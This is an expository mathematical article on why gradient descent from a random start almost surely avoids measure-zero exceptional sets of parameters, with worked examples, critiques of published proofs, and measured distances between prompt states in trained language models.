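# Gradient descent and the probability that trained parameters lie in non-generic positions

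## What does it mean for trained parameters to be in a generic position?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, which are called parameters and are set by training. Together, the parameters form a single point, θ, in a space with one dimension for each parameter, so a network with a billion parameters is a point in a billion-dimensional space. Many theorems about neural networks hold at almost every point of that space and fail only on an *exceptional set* that has no volume. A point outside this set is in *generic position* with respect to it. Applying such a theorem to a trained network also requires that training did not end inside the exceptional set.

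Some current papers assume that premise. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a trained transformer (the network design behind today's language models) has probability zero of reproducing certain computer programs on inputs of every length, if it can use only a limited range of intermediate reasoning. One condition of the theorem, which they call "clearly reasonable", is that the probability distribution of the trained parameters has a density (defined below). In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) instead derive the premise from a random start and the form of the training step. Their exceptional set consists of the parameters at which a language model has a *collision*, meaning that two different prompts give exactly the same internal state. *Verbalizing Subliminal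 Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends their theorem from internal states to the model's output probabilities, with the warning that the extension "inherits all caveats and assumptions" of the original.

### A training step as a movement in space

The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how badly the network does, usually its average error over the training examples. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists the slope of the loss in each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the other way, by an amount that depends on a positive number η, the step size:

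θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

This function from old parameters to new ones is the *gradient descent map*. Stochastic gradient descent, the most common variant, computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so it applies a slightly different map at each step. Random initialisation uses a random number generator to choose the starting parameters, typically from a Gaussian or uniform distribution.

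A network with two weights has a plane as its parameter space. Suppose the network multiplies its input x by a weight b and the result by a weight a, so that it outputs abx. With one training example, whose input and desired output are both 1, and the loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). A gradient descent step with η = 0.1 from a = 2, b = 1 leads to a = 1.9, b = 0.8. The output on the training example falls from 2 to 1.52, and the loss from 0.5 to about 0.135. The perfect solutions form the curve ab = 1. The two axes are an exceptional set, where at least one weight is exactly zero and the network outputs zero for every input.

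The starting point is random, so we can picture a cloud of possible starting points, denser where the initialisation distribution makes a start more likely. Each training step moves the whole cloud. Whether training has a positive probability of ending on the axes depends on whether these steps can concentrate part of the cloud on them.

### Measure zero and density

A set has *measure zero*, or is a *null set*, if boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. For example, n squares of side 1/n can cover a line segment of length 1 in the plane, and their total area, 1/n, approaches zero as n grows. A union of countably many null sets is also null, so the two coordinate axes, which consist of countably many such segments, together form a null set.

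A probability law has a *density* (is absolutely continuous) if it gives probability zero to every null set. Gaussian and uniform laws on the plane have one. A law that draws a at random and sets b to exactly zero has no density, because all of its probability lies on one axis.

An initialisation law with a density therefore starts training off the axes with probability one, but a training step could still move the parameters onto them. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives an example with a single parameter θ, where the loss is ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 between −2 and 2, and θ² elsewhere. Beyond 2 in either direction the gradient is 2θ, so a step of size η = 0.5 sends every starting point there to 0. After that step, 0 has positive probability even though the initial law had a density. With η = 0.25, the same starting points move to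 θ/2 and stay spread out.

A map is *non-singular* if the preimage of every null set, meaning all the points that the map sends into it, is also null. In the example with η = 0.5, the preimage of the single point 0 includes two half-lines, so the map is singular. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that the maps of standard networks are non-singular for almost every step size, so if the initial parameters have a density, the parameters still have one after any finite number of steps.

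### What exceptional positions look like

Exceptional sets usually come from an exact coincidence among the parameters. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies such coincidences in small networks that compute d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function and each i is one hidden neuron. If two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (bⱼ, cⱼ), a single neuron with outgoing weight aᵢ + aⱼ can replace both. The network can also lose a neuron without changing its output if one neuron's incoming weight and bias are the exact negatives of another's, or if some aᵢ or bᵢ is zero. Sussmann showed in 1992 that these are the only such cases.

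A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, its embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that if two tokens have identical embeddings, then any two prompts that differ only in swapping one of these tokens for the other collide. This coincidence requires the two embeddings to be exactly equal in every coordinate.

A square weight matrix is singular if its determinant is zero. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s), the condition is ps − qr = 0, which describes a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. A singular matrix sends some non-zero vectors to zero, so multiplying by it loses information.

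The ReLU, a very common neuron, outputs max{0, z} for input z. Its graph has a corner at z = 0, so it has no derivative there. For a fixed training input x, the neuron's input z = wx + b is zero only on a line in the plane of w and b.

In this last case, the parameters that make a ReLU neuron's input exactly zero need not form a null set. Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons in a row, with weights w₁ and w₂, no biases, and an input of 1. Whenever w₁ is negative, the first neuron outputs zero, so the second neuron's input is exactly zero. This happens on half of the (w₁, w₂) plane. The gradient is still defined there because the network's output is constantly zero. The corners where the gradient is undefined all lie on the two axes. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar therefore have to separate such harmless regions from their boundaries in their proof.

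Most proofs that an exceptional set is null use the fact that a real-analytic function on a connected domain is zero either everywhere or only on a null set. A function is *real-analytic* if it equals its Taylor series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and tanh are real-analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. The determinant is a polynomial and equals 1 at the identity matrix, so the singular matrices form a null set. Nikolaou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the squared distance between a model's internal states for two prompts. They construct one parameter setting at which this distance is not zero, so the settings at which the two states coincide form a null set.

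Qiao and colleagues use a covering argument to prove their measure-zero result. They show that in a fixed transformer with L layers, changing any one token except the last in a text of length n shifts the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. Two long inputs that differ in few tokens but need different answers therefore get nearly the same scores, and only a finely tuned output bias can separate them. The biases that work lie in thin slabs, and under the paper's limit on intermediate reasoning, the total volume of these slabs shrinks to zero as n grows.

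### Two meanings of "generic"

Mathematicians also call a property "generic" in a topological sense if it holds on an open dense set or, more broadly, on a countable intersection of such sets. A set is open if each of its points has a small ball around it inside the set, and dense if every ball, however small, contains one of its points.

An open dense set can fill only a tiny fraction of a space, although the term suggests nearly all of it. *Prevalence* (Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, 1992) collects examples. We can build one by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal pieces for each whole number n above 10, keeping the first 1/2ⁿ of each piece without its endpoints, and combining everything we kept. The combined set is open because the kept parts exclude their endpoints, and dense because every interval between 0 and 1, however short, contains some of them. The parts kept for each n have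 total length 1/2ⁿ, so the combined set has length below 1/2¹⁰, and a uniform random draw from the interval misses it more than 999 times in 1,000.

Open dense sets of small measure also arise naturally. One example comes from Arnold's family of circle maps, x → x + ω + ε sin x. For every ε between 0 and 1, the values of ω that give a stable repeating orbit form an open dense set, but the total length of that set goes to zero as ε goes to zero.

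A claim about probability must use the measure sense of "generic". For collisions the two senses agree, as *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) makes explicit. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so unless some pair of prompts collides at every parameter setting, the parameters with a collision form a finite union of closed null sets. That union is itself closed and null, so its complement is open and dense. Because the complement is open, a network without collisions still has none after any small enough change to its parameters, but openness alone doesn't determine how small the change must be.

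### On the set, near the set, and selected

Arguments from genericity tend to conflate three claims: that the parameters do not lie on a given null set, that they are unlikely to lie near it, and that no person or process selected them to defeat a test. If the parameters' distribution has a density, only the first claim follows.

If the two weights a and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of landing exactly on an axis is zero, and the chance of landing within 0.01 of one is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. With 1,000 weights drawn from the same distribution, the chance that at least one lies within 0.01 of zero is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. So a random network of that size has, with probability one, no weight equal to zero, but it is nearly certain to be within 0.01 of a network that does.

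Points near an exceptional set can cause much of the same trouble as points on it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001) is not singular, but in a linear system with this matrix, changing the right-hand side from (2, 2) to (2, 2.0001) changes the solution from (2, 0) to (1, 1). Numerical analysts measure this sensitivity with a condition number, which in many problems is bounded by the inverse of the distance to the exceptional set. They therefore estimate the volume of a tube around the set, meaning all points within a given distance of it. *On the volume of tubular neighborhoods of real algebraic varieties* (2012) bounds the probability that a uniform random point in a ball falls into such a tube, using the degrees of the polynomials that define the set. Bürgisser, Cucker and Lotz, in *The probability that a small perturbation of a numerical analysis problem is difficult*,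 estimate the part of a tube that lies within a small disc, which covers random disturbances to one particular input. Both estimates require a distance and a specific probability distribution, which are not given by the fact that a set has measure zero.

For neural networks, it can also be much harder to determine whether parameters are near a non-generic set than whether they are in it. Farrugia-Roberts shows that finding how many neurons a small tanh network needs takes little more than sorting its neurons. Deciding whether some network within a given distance needs at most r neurons is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Farrugia-Roberts also remarks that learning exerts "a non-random selection pressure", so null sets may matter in practice.

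Someone can rig a network's parameters without restricting them to a null set. Suppose a reviewer accepts the two-weight network if its output on the input 1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Someone who wants a large error that still passes can draw the parameters uniformly from a disc of radius 0.001 around the point a = 1.09, b = 1. This distribution has a density, and every draw is generic with respect to the axes, lying more than 0.99 from both. Every draw also passes the review, with an output close to 1.09.

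### The exceptional set has to come before the draw

A random draw from a distribution with a density always lands on some point, even though each point has measure zero and therefore probability zero. So we can infer that the parameters lie outside a measure-zero set only if the choice of set did not depend on the draw.

Probability theorists know this restriction from Cournot's principle, which connects the mathematics to events in the world. In its strong form, according to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, the principle is that an event of small or zero probability, singled out before a single trial, will not happen on that trial. Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov all accepted this form. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) points out that without the advance choice, every single history of a repeated experiment may have a minute probability, so a literal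 reading would rule out all of them, "and thus any reality".

The same is true in the plane of a and b. Each straight line through the origin is null, and a random draw misses any particular one with probability one. But every point of the plane lies on such a line, so computing the ratio of the finished weights and finding that they lie on a null line is not a discovery.

This restriction does not require anyone to name a single coincidence in advance. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, and the union of their collision sets is null, so the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues still applies when somebody trains a model first and then searches every pair. An uncountable union of null sets need not be null. For example, each line through the origin has zero area, but together these lines cover the whole plane. An exceptional set may also depend on the training data,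 as the corners of a ReLU network do, provided the data were chosen independently of the random initialization.

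## Why does a finite run of gradient descent almost never land on a measure-zero set?

A gradient descent step lands in a measure-zero set N exactly when it starts in the preimage of N. If the initial parameters have a probability density and this preimage also has measure zero, then the parameters avoid N after one step with probability one.

The two-weight network from the previous section, with output abx and loss ½(ab − 1)², gives an example of such a preimage. A step of size 0.1 changes b to b − 0.1(ab − 1)a, which is zero exactly when b = a/(a² − 10). The starting points that land on the axis b = 0, such as a = 2, b = −1/3, therefore form a curve with three branches. This curve has no area, so a random start has probability zero of lying on it. By symmetry, the points that land on the axis a = 0 also form a curve.

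### The proof for one step

Near any point θ, a smooth map acts almost like multiplication by a matrix, its Jacobian. For the gradient descent map, the Jacobian is I − ηH(θ), where I is the identity matrix and H(θ) is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₚ of the Hessian give the curvature of the loss in p perpendicular directions, where p is the number of parameters. In the i-th direction, a step multiplies small distances by |1 − ηλᵢ|, so it multiplies the volume of a small region by the absolute value of

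det(I − ηH(θ)) = (1 − ηλ₁)(1 − ηλ₂) ⋯ (1 − ηλₚ).

This determinant is zero wherever one of the curvatures equals 1/η. There, the step flattens small regions in one direction. For the two-weight network with η = 0.1, the determinant is 0.99 − 0.1(a² + b²) + 0.04ab − 0.03a²b², which is zero only on a closed curve around the origin. The curve crosses the axes about 3.15 from the origin.

Nikolaou and colleagues and Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar both build on the following proof, which applies to any real-analytic loss.

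1. The initial law has a density.
2. Derivatives, sums and products of real-analytic functions are real-analytic. So the determinant is a real-analytic function of θ, and it is zero either everywhere or only on a null set C. The proof needs a separate argument to rule out "everywhere".
3. Around each point outside C, the inverse function theorem provides a small ball on which the step is one-to-one and has a smooth inverse. Smooth maps send null sets to null sets, so only a null set of points in that ball can land in N.
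4. Countably many of these balls are enough to cover everything outside C, and a countable union of null sets is null. Adding C, which is also null, gives the whole preimage of N. The step is therefore non-singular.
5. The parameters after one step now have a density, so they can serve as the start of the next step. Repeating the argument T times gives a density after T steps.

The step may send several starting points to the same place, and it may shrink the distribution severely. At almost every point, the new density is the sum, over all the starting points that lead there, of the old density divided by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, so small determinants produce large densities. For example, with the loss ½λθ² for a single parameter and ηλ = 0.9, each step divides the distance from zero by ten, so a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 has standard deviation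 10⁻¹⁰ after ten steps. It still has a density, and the probability that θ is exactly zero is zero. The guarantee holds for every finite number of steps, but not for the limit of an infinite run, which in this example is zero from every starting point.

### Step sizes that collapse the cloud

With the same loss and η = 1/λ, one step sends every starting θ to θ − (1/λ)λθ = 0. The determinant, 1 − ηλ, is then zero everywhere, so step 2 of the proof fails. This step size also minimises the loss fastest, so someone tuning η for speed would have good reason to choose it.

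The same failure can occur in a single direction. If the loss is ½λx² + y⁴ and η = 1/λ, a step sends (x, y) to (0, y − 4y³/λ), which collapses the plane onto a line. In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian is constant and depends only on the inputs. If η is the reciprocal of one of its non-zero eigenvalues, one step puts the parameters on a hyperplane.

When a loss is made of several analytic pieces, a gradient descent step can collapse some of them and not others. In the one-parameter example of Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, the curvature is 2 at every point beyond ±2, so a step with η = 0.5 collapses those two half-lines, while a step with η = 0.25 does not. Between −2 and 2, the curvature is 6θ² − 6, so even with η = 0.5 the determinant of the step's Jacobian is zero only at the two points where θ² = 4/3.

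ReLU networks can have such pieces too. Suppose a network outputs c + v·max{0, wx + u}, and its training inputs lie between 0 and 1. If w and u are both negative, the neuron outputs zero on every training input, so the network outputs c. The average of ½(c − y)² over the desired outputs y then has curvature 1 in c and no curvature in the other parameters. With η = 1, one step makes c exactly equal to the mean of the desired outputs. If the initialisation draws w and u independently from Gaussians centred on zero, this happens in at least a quarter of runs.

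These bad step sizes are rare. At any given point θ, the determinant is a polynomial in η of degree at most p. It equals 1 at η = 0, because a step of size zero moves nothing, so it has at most p roots. For any other η, the determinant is non-zero at θ and so, if the loss is analytic, zero only on a null set. An analytic loss with p parameters therefore has at most p step sizes that can cause a collapse. A ReLU network's loss is analytic on each of countably many connected regions, and each region adds at most p bad step sizes, so the bad step sizes are still countable.

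A theorem about almost all step sizes guarantees nothing for a particular value such as 0.001, and people choose step sizes rather than drawing them from a density. The bad values are reciprocals of curvatures that stay constant over a whole region. In linear regression, these curvatures depend on the training inputs, so a round number chosen beforehand would equal one of the bad values only by coincidence. But in the ReLU example the curvature is 1 whatever the data, so the bad value is η = 1, a round number that someone might choose. Theorems that cover every step size in some range are therefore useful.

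### Showing that the determinant is not always zero

The older way to do this was to assume that no curvature of the loss exceeds some constant K and to take η below 1/K, which makes every factor 1 − ηλᵢ positive. Lee and colleagues used this assumption in 2019 to prove that gradient descent almost always avoids saddle points. Few neural networks satisfy it. In the two-weight network, for example, one curvature at the perfect solutions ab = 1 is a² + b², which has no upper limit.

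Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, removed the assumption for linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. With squared error, the loss of such a network is a polynomial in the weights, and so is the determinant. To show that this polynomial is not zero everywhere, they study the global minima. The Hessian has some zero eigenvalues there, each contributing a factor of 1 to the determinant. The other eigenvalues grow without limit farther out along the set of minima, so eventually they all exceed 1/η and none of their factors is zero. In the two-weight network, the determinant on the curve ab = 1 is 1 − η(a² + b²), which is negative far from the origin.

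The result holds for every positive step size, but only if the network has at least two weight matrices. With only one, the network is a linear regression, and the result can fail at the step sizes that collapse a quadratic loss.

The same paper also claims, in a more general theorem, non-singularity at every step size for any analytic loss with at least one non-constant Hessian eigenvalue. This is false, because another eigenvalue may equal 1/η everywhere. For example, the loss ½λx² + y⁴ has the non-constant eigenvalue 12y², yet gradient descent with step size 1/λ maps the whole plane onto a line. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar repeat the faulty step in their 2025 proof, but they claim the result only for almost all step sizes, which the argument with the polynomial in η establishes.

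That argument applies to any network with an analytic loss. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a more specific theorem for transformers with analytic activations such as tanh or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). It covers every step size between 0 and 1, and the step size may change from step to step. They only need to find one parameter setting where the determinant is not zero, and they use the one where every parameter is zero.

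The calculation concerns the model's last layer, which rescales the final internal state to a standard size, multiplies it by a list of numbers γ, adds another list β, and multiplies the result by a matrix U to give one score for each token in the vocabulary. The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. When all parameters are zero, the internal state is also zero, and to second order around this point, the scores depend on the parameters only through the product Uβ.

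Let w be the uniform distribution over the vocabulary minus the target distribution, which is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores at this point. The Hessian then has the eigenvalues ‖w‖ and −‖w‖, each d times, where d is the length of β and ‖w‖ is the length of w. All its other eigenvalues are zero. Therefore

det(I − ηH) = (1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ.

If the target is a single token from a vocabulary of n tokens, ‖w‖² = 1 − 1/n. The length of w is below 1 for every other target too, so the determinant is positive for every η between 0 and 1. For a batch of several examples, w is the average of their vectors, so its length is also below 1. With η = 0.001, d = 768 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the determinant is about 0.9992.

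One lemma in the paper's appendix is wrong as stated. It implies that if one factor of a product is zero at the chosen point, certain mixed second derivatives of the product are also zero there. The product ξψ is a counterexample, since its mixed second derivative at the origin is 1. The eigenvalues are still correct, because the doubtful mixed derivatives, those between U and γ, are multiplied by the internal state, which is zero when all the embeddings are zero.

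At this setting every internal state is zero, so all prompts collide. This does not affect the proof, which uses the setting only to show that the determinant is nonzero somewhere.

### Networks with corners

ReLU networks are not analytic at their corners, so Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use a weaker property. They call a function almost everywhere analytic if it is analytic on an open set whose complement has measure zero. If the loss has this property, the proof applies on the open set, and the complement can add only a measure-zero set to any preimage.

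It is difficult to show that the loss is analytic almost everywhere, because a network is a composition of layers, and composing functions that are analytic almost everywhere can produce one that is not. For example, let h be a continuous function of one variable that has no derivative anywhere, such as Weierstrass's function. Define f(x, y) as h(x) when y = 0 and as 0 otherwise. Then f is analytic everywhere except on the line y = 0, which has measure zero. Now let g(x) = (x, 0), which is analytic everywhere. The composition f(g(x)) equals h(x), which is analytic nowhere. The chain rule doesn't apply because g maps every point into the measure-zero set where f is not analytic.

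The free weights in each layer of a neural network prevent this. A layer multiplies the previous layer's output z by its own weight matrix W, then applies its activation function σ. If z is not zero, Wz can take any value as W varies, and only a null set of matrices W puts Wz on a corner of σ. This holds for each fixed setting of the earlier weights, so by Fubini's theorem, which computes a volume by adding up slices, the set of all pairs of earlier weights and W that hit a corner is also null.

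If z is zero, Wz is zero for every W. When z is also zero for all nearby settings of the earlier weights, the layer's output is constant there and therefore analytic. The other points where z is zero lie on the boundary of the region where z is zero. In the earlier example of two ReLU neurons in a row, this boundary is the line w₁ = 0. The proof works through the layers one at a time, showing at each layer that the output is analytic almost everywhere and that this boundary has measure zero.

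The main theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and softmax attention layers, at almost all step sizes and for any training data. However, the proof in the appendix for convolutional layers requires generic data. A convolutional layer forces some entries of W to be equal, so Wz can no longer take every value as W varies. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar argue that noisy data avoid the bad cases.

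The result is still a conjecture for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. Unrolling such a network gives a deep network with many copies of each weight matrix. The parameter settings in which all copies are equal form a measure-zero subspace of the larger parameter space. That subspace could lie entirely inside the set where the larger network's output fails to be analytic, just as g sends every point into the bad line in the counterexample. The conjecture matters only for activations with corners. A recurrent network of tanh neurons has an analytic loss, so the argument using the polynomial in η already covers it.

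Neither theorem covers a transformer with ReLU neurons. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar's proof does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and which transformers use. They expect that extending the proof would need only routine changes, but they do not carry these out. Nikolaou and colleagues require analytic activations, and ReLU is not analytic.

### Minibatches, early stopping and the best of several runs

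Training involves many choices, some of which depend on how the run is going. The argument still holds as long as there are only countably many possibilities. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of countably many events A₁, A₂, … happens is at most P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …, which is zero if every term is zero.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples and a run takes 100 steps with batches of 10. There are about 10²³⁴² possible sequences of batches. For each fixed sequence, the run is a composition of non-singular maps, so it ends in the null set N with probability zero. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these sequences leads into N is also zero. The result therefore holds however the batches are chosen, even if the choice depends on the current parameters. This is why Nikolaou and colleagues can allow adversarial batch selection.

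Early stopping also has probability zero of leaving the parameters in N. If a run that stops early ends in N, its parameters were in N after step 1, or after step 2, and so on, and each of these events has probability zero. Searching over a finite list of step sizes adds only finitely many cases, so the probability remains zero as long as the list contains no bad step size.

Choosing the best of several runs changes the distribution of the final parameters. The probability that the chosen run lies in a given region is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual runs, so it is zero if each of those is zero. With 20 independent runs that each have a 1 per cent chance of ending close to an exceptional set, selection could raise the chance to as much as 18 per cent.

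Continuous randomness, such as Gaussian noise added to the training images, has uncountably many possible values, so the union bound does not apply. But if the noise is independent of the parameters, the probability of landing on the measure-zero set is zero for each fixed value of the noise, so the average over all values is also zero. von Strauss uses this averaging to cover random updates in general, assuming that each update is non-singular once its random part is fixed.

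The argument can fail if a continuous quantity, such as the step size η, is chosen after looking at the parameters. From a = 2, b = 1, a step with η = 0.5 leads to a = 1.5, b = 0, which is on an axis. Choosing η = b/((ab − 1)a) gives b = 0 from any start with positive weights and ab > 1, and these starts fill a region of positive area. Each fixed η sends only a null set of starts to the axis, but the union of these sets over all η covers the whole region.

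### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

People rarely train large models with plain gradient descent. Momentum keeps a velocity v. At each step, it replaces v with βv − η∇L(θ), where β is between 0 and 1, and then adds the new v to θ. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first average by the sum of a small constant ε and the square root of the second, then subtracts η times the result from the parameter. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step. AdamW, a popular version of Adam, uses decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a term to the gradient.

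The published proofs cover little of this. von Strauss asserts that Adam's updates are non-singular, but justifies this with the Jacobian of plain gradient descent, I − ηH. The argument also excludes clipping, projections and low-precision updates. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove their result for gradient descent with any batches and any step-size schedule, and suggest that their techniques could extend to other optimisers. Nikolaou and colleagues also treat only gradient descent steps.

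The existing theorem also covers plain gradient descent with weight decay. Multiplying the weights by 1 − ηκ and then subtracting η∇L(θ) is the same as taking a gradient descent step on the loss L(θ) + ½κ‖θ‖². The extra term is a polynomial, so the new loss is almost everywhere analytic if the old one was, and the step is non-singular for almost all η.

With momentum, the map from one pair (θ, v) to the next multiplies volume by βᵖ for any loss and step size, so it is non-singular for every positive β. But training normally starts with v = 0, and the pairs with v = 0 form a null set in the space of all pairs. The starting pair therefore has no density, so the map's non-singularity does not guarantee that later pairs have one.

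For analytic losses, we can avoid this problem by extending the argument about the polynomial in η. For a fixed sequence of batches, the parameters after T steps are an analytic function of θ₀ and η, and so is the Jacobian determinant of the map from θ₀ to θ_T. At η = 0, the velocity stays zero, so the parameters don't move and the determinant is 1. With θ₀ fixed, the determinant is therefore an analytic function of η that is not zero everywhere, so it has only countably many zeros. For every other η, the determinant is non-zero at θ₀, so it vanishes only on a null set of starting points. Even across all run lengths and batch sequences, this argument excludes only countably many step sizes.

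The square root in Adam has no derivative at zero, so the update may fail to be analytic where the average squared gradient is zero. This is not a problem if every step uses the whole training set, because almost every initialization gives each parameter that affects the loss a non-zero first gradient, and the running average of its squared gradients stays positive from then on. The argument for momentum then applies. It also holds with decoupled weight decay, whose shrinkage factor is also 1 when η = 0.

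With minibatches, a parameter's gradient may be exactly zero for many steps, as with the embedding of a rare token that no batch has yet contained. The embedding's average squared gradient is still zero when the token first appears, and the argument does not cover this case because the square root is not analytic at zero. Placing ε inside the square root fixes this by making the update analytic everywhere. For ReLU networks, the argument fails even with momentum, because changing η can move the run across a point where the loss is not differentiable.

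### A fixed start and random labels

The random start is not the only possible source of genericity. Suppose the starting parameters are fixed, and the desired outputs contain continuous noise, such as measurement error. In the two-weight network, let the start be a = 2, b = 1, with training input 1 and a random label y. After one step with η = 0.1,

a = 1.8 + 0.1y and b = 0.6 + 0.2y.

The parameters land on an axis only if y is −18 or −3. If y has a density, this has probability zero.

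This guarantee is weaker than the one from a random start, however. Whatever the label, the new parameters lie on the line b = 2a − 3, which is a null set, so they have no density. In general, if there are fewer labels than parameters, varying the labels can move the trained parameters only within a null set, so we cannot prove that training avoids every null set.

We can still check one exceptional set at a time. Suppose the set consists of the parameters at which some analytic function q is zero. In a network with analytic activations and squared error, the parameters after T steps are an analytic function of the labels, and so is the value of q at those parameters. This value is therefore zero either for all labels or for almost none. If training ends outside the exceptional set for one choice of labels, it does so for almost every choice.

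Sometimes no such labels exist. If the two weights start out equal, both components of the gradient are equal, so the weights stay equal whatever the label. If both weights start at zero, the gradient is zero and they never move. Random initialization has probability zero of producing either start, but a fixed initialization may produce one.

Labels from a finite list, such as object categories or the next token in a text, have no density, so this variant does not apply to them. But the same check is useful when a program draws the weights at random and starts every bias at zero. The initial parameters then have no density, but with analytic activations the trained parameters are still an analytic function of the random weights. If training from one draw of the weights ends outside the exceptional set, then training from almost every draw does too.

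## How close do trained language models come to an exceptional set?

After a random start and any finite number of gradient descent steps, a transformer has probability zero of having a collision. This result doesn't establish how far apart the internal states of different prompts are, but two studies have measured these distances in trained models. Nikolaou and colleagues released their measurements with the theorem in October 2025 and presented both at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In November 2025, von Strauss released measurements on other models and with coarser rounding.

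### Why the collision set has measure zero

A transformer represents each token as an embedding, a list of d numbers, and updates it at each layer. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final embedding, which we call the prompt's state.

The distance between two prompts' states is zero either for all parameter settings or only on a null set of them, so the proof needs just one setting that gives the prompts different states. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues set all the layers to zero, which makes the state equal to the last token's embedding, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, they differ at an earlier position, and one attention head can separate them. The head gives each position a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. With suitable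 parameters, the last position puts nearly all its weight on the first position where the prompts differ, which brings the differing token into the state.

There are finitely many pairs, so the union of their collision sets is null too.

Prompts of different lengths can also end in the same token. For these, the proof uses the position vectors that models such as GPT-2 add to the embeddings, and gives the two last positions different vectors. Llama, Mistral and many other recent models instead use rotary encoding, in which position affects only the weights in the attention averages. Some pairs of prompts can then collide at every parameter setting, such as a single token and the same token twice. All positions in both prompts start with the same embedding, so attention averages identical vectors and its weights make no difference. The two final states are equal after the first layer and,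 by the same reasoning, after every later one. Llama and Mistral avoid this collision by putting a special start token before each prompt, so that the average includes a different vector. Von Strauss's version of the theorem makes an exception for such cases.

The theorem also requires analytic activation functions, and Nikolaou and colleagues find that all 18 open models they list use them. However, seven of the 18 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few subnetworks chosen by a score. A tiny change in the parameters can change which subnetworks are chosen, so these models as a whole are not analytic.

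A short extension of the proof shows that their collision sets are still null. For a given pair of prompts, there are only finitely many ways to choose the subnetworks. If we fix the choices, the distance between the states is analytic again. The settings described above still separate the prompts, because they make every subnetwork output zero. Any collision in the real model is a collision under one of these fixed choices, so the collision set lies in a finite union of null sets. The same argument works for ReLU transformers if we fix which neurons are on.

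### Measured distances between prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general text collections and Python code. At each layer they compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs and found no collisions. The smallest distances they measured in four models were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
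| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

All of these are far above 10⁻⁶, the study's threshold for a collision. But ordinary changes in how a computer does the arithmetic also move a state much farther than 10⁻⁶. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the states that TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, computes for the same prompt in two common 16-bit number formats. Over 50 mathematics prompts, the two versions differ by an average of 0.0021 in the first layer and 0.934 in the last. Switching formats appears to move a state about as far as the distance between the closest pair of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, though the comparison is rough because the models are different.

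This matters to someone who intercepts a state and tries to match it against states computed on another machine. It does not make the two prompts collide, because computing both states in the same format still gives two different results.

The distances in the table grow from the first layer to the last, probably mostly because the states themselves get longer. Von Strauss observed this lengthening in Llama 3 and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of a state, the separation was roughly the same at every layer and model size. Relative to their length, the Llama states were farther apart than the Qwen states.

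Both studies measure distances between states, not the distance from the parameters to the collision set. Moving the embeddings of any two tokens to the midpoint between them creates a collision, and it moves the parameters by the distance between the two embeddings divided by √2. This gives an upper bound on the parameters' distance from the collision set. A lower bound would require knowing how quickly the states change as the parameters move.

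### What a sample of prompts can show

The absence of collisions among 100,000 prompts suggests that two random prompts from similar text collide with a probability of at most about 2 in a billion. A higher rate would have produced at least one collision in the sample more than 95 per cent of the time, assuming the prompts are independent. This bound covers the case where collisions are hardest to detect for a given rate, which is when all the colliding prompts share one state. If a fraction f of prompts share that state, the sample contains at most one of them, and therefore no collision, with probability of about (1 + 100,000f)e^(−100,000f). This falls to 5 per cent when f is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the probability that two random prompts collide is then f², which gives the bound.

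The limit applies only to prompts drawn from the same mixture of texts. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected were nearly identical Python snippets, often differing only in trailing blank lines. Random sampling rarely produces such near-duplicates, so it can easily miss the pairs most likely to be close.

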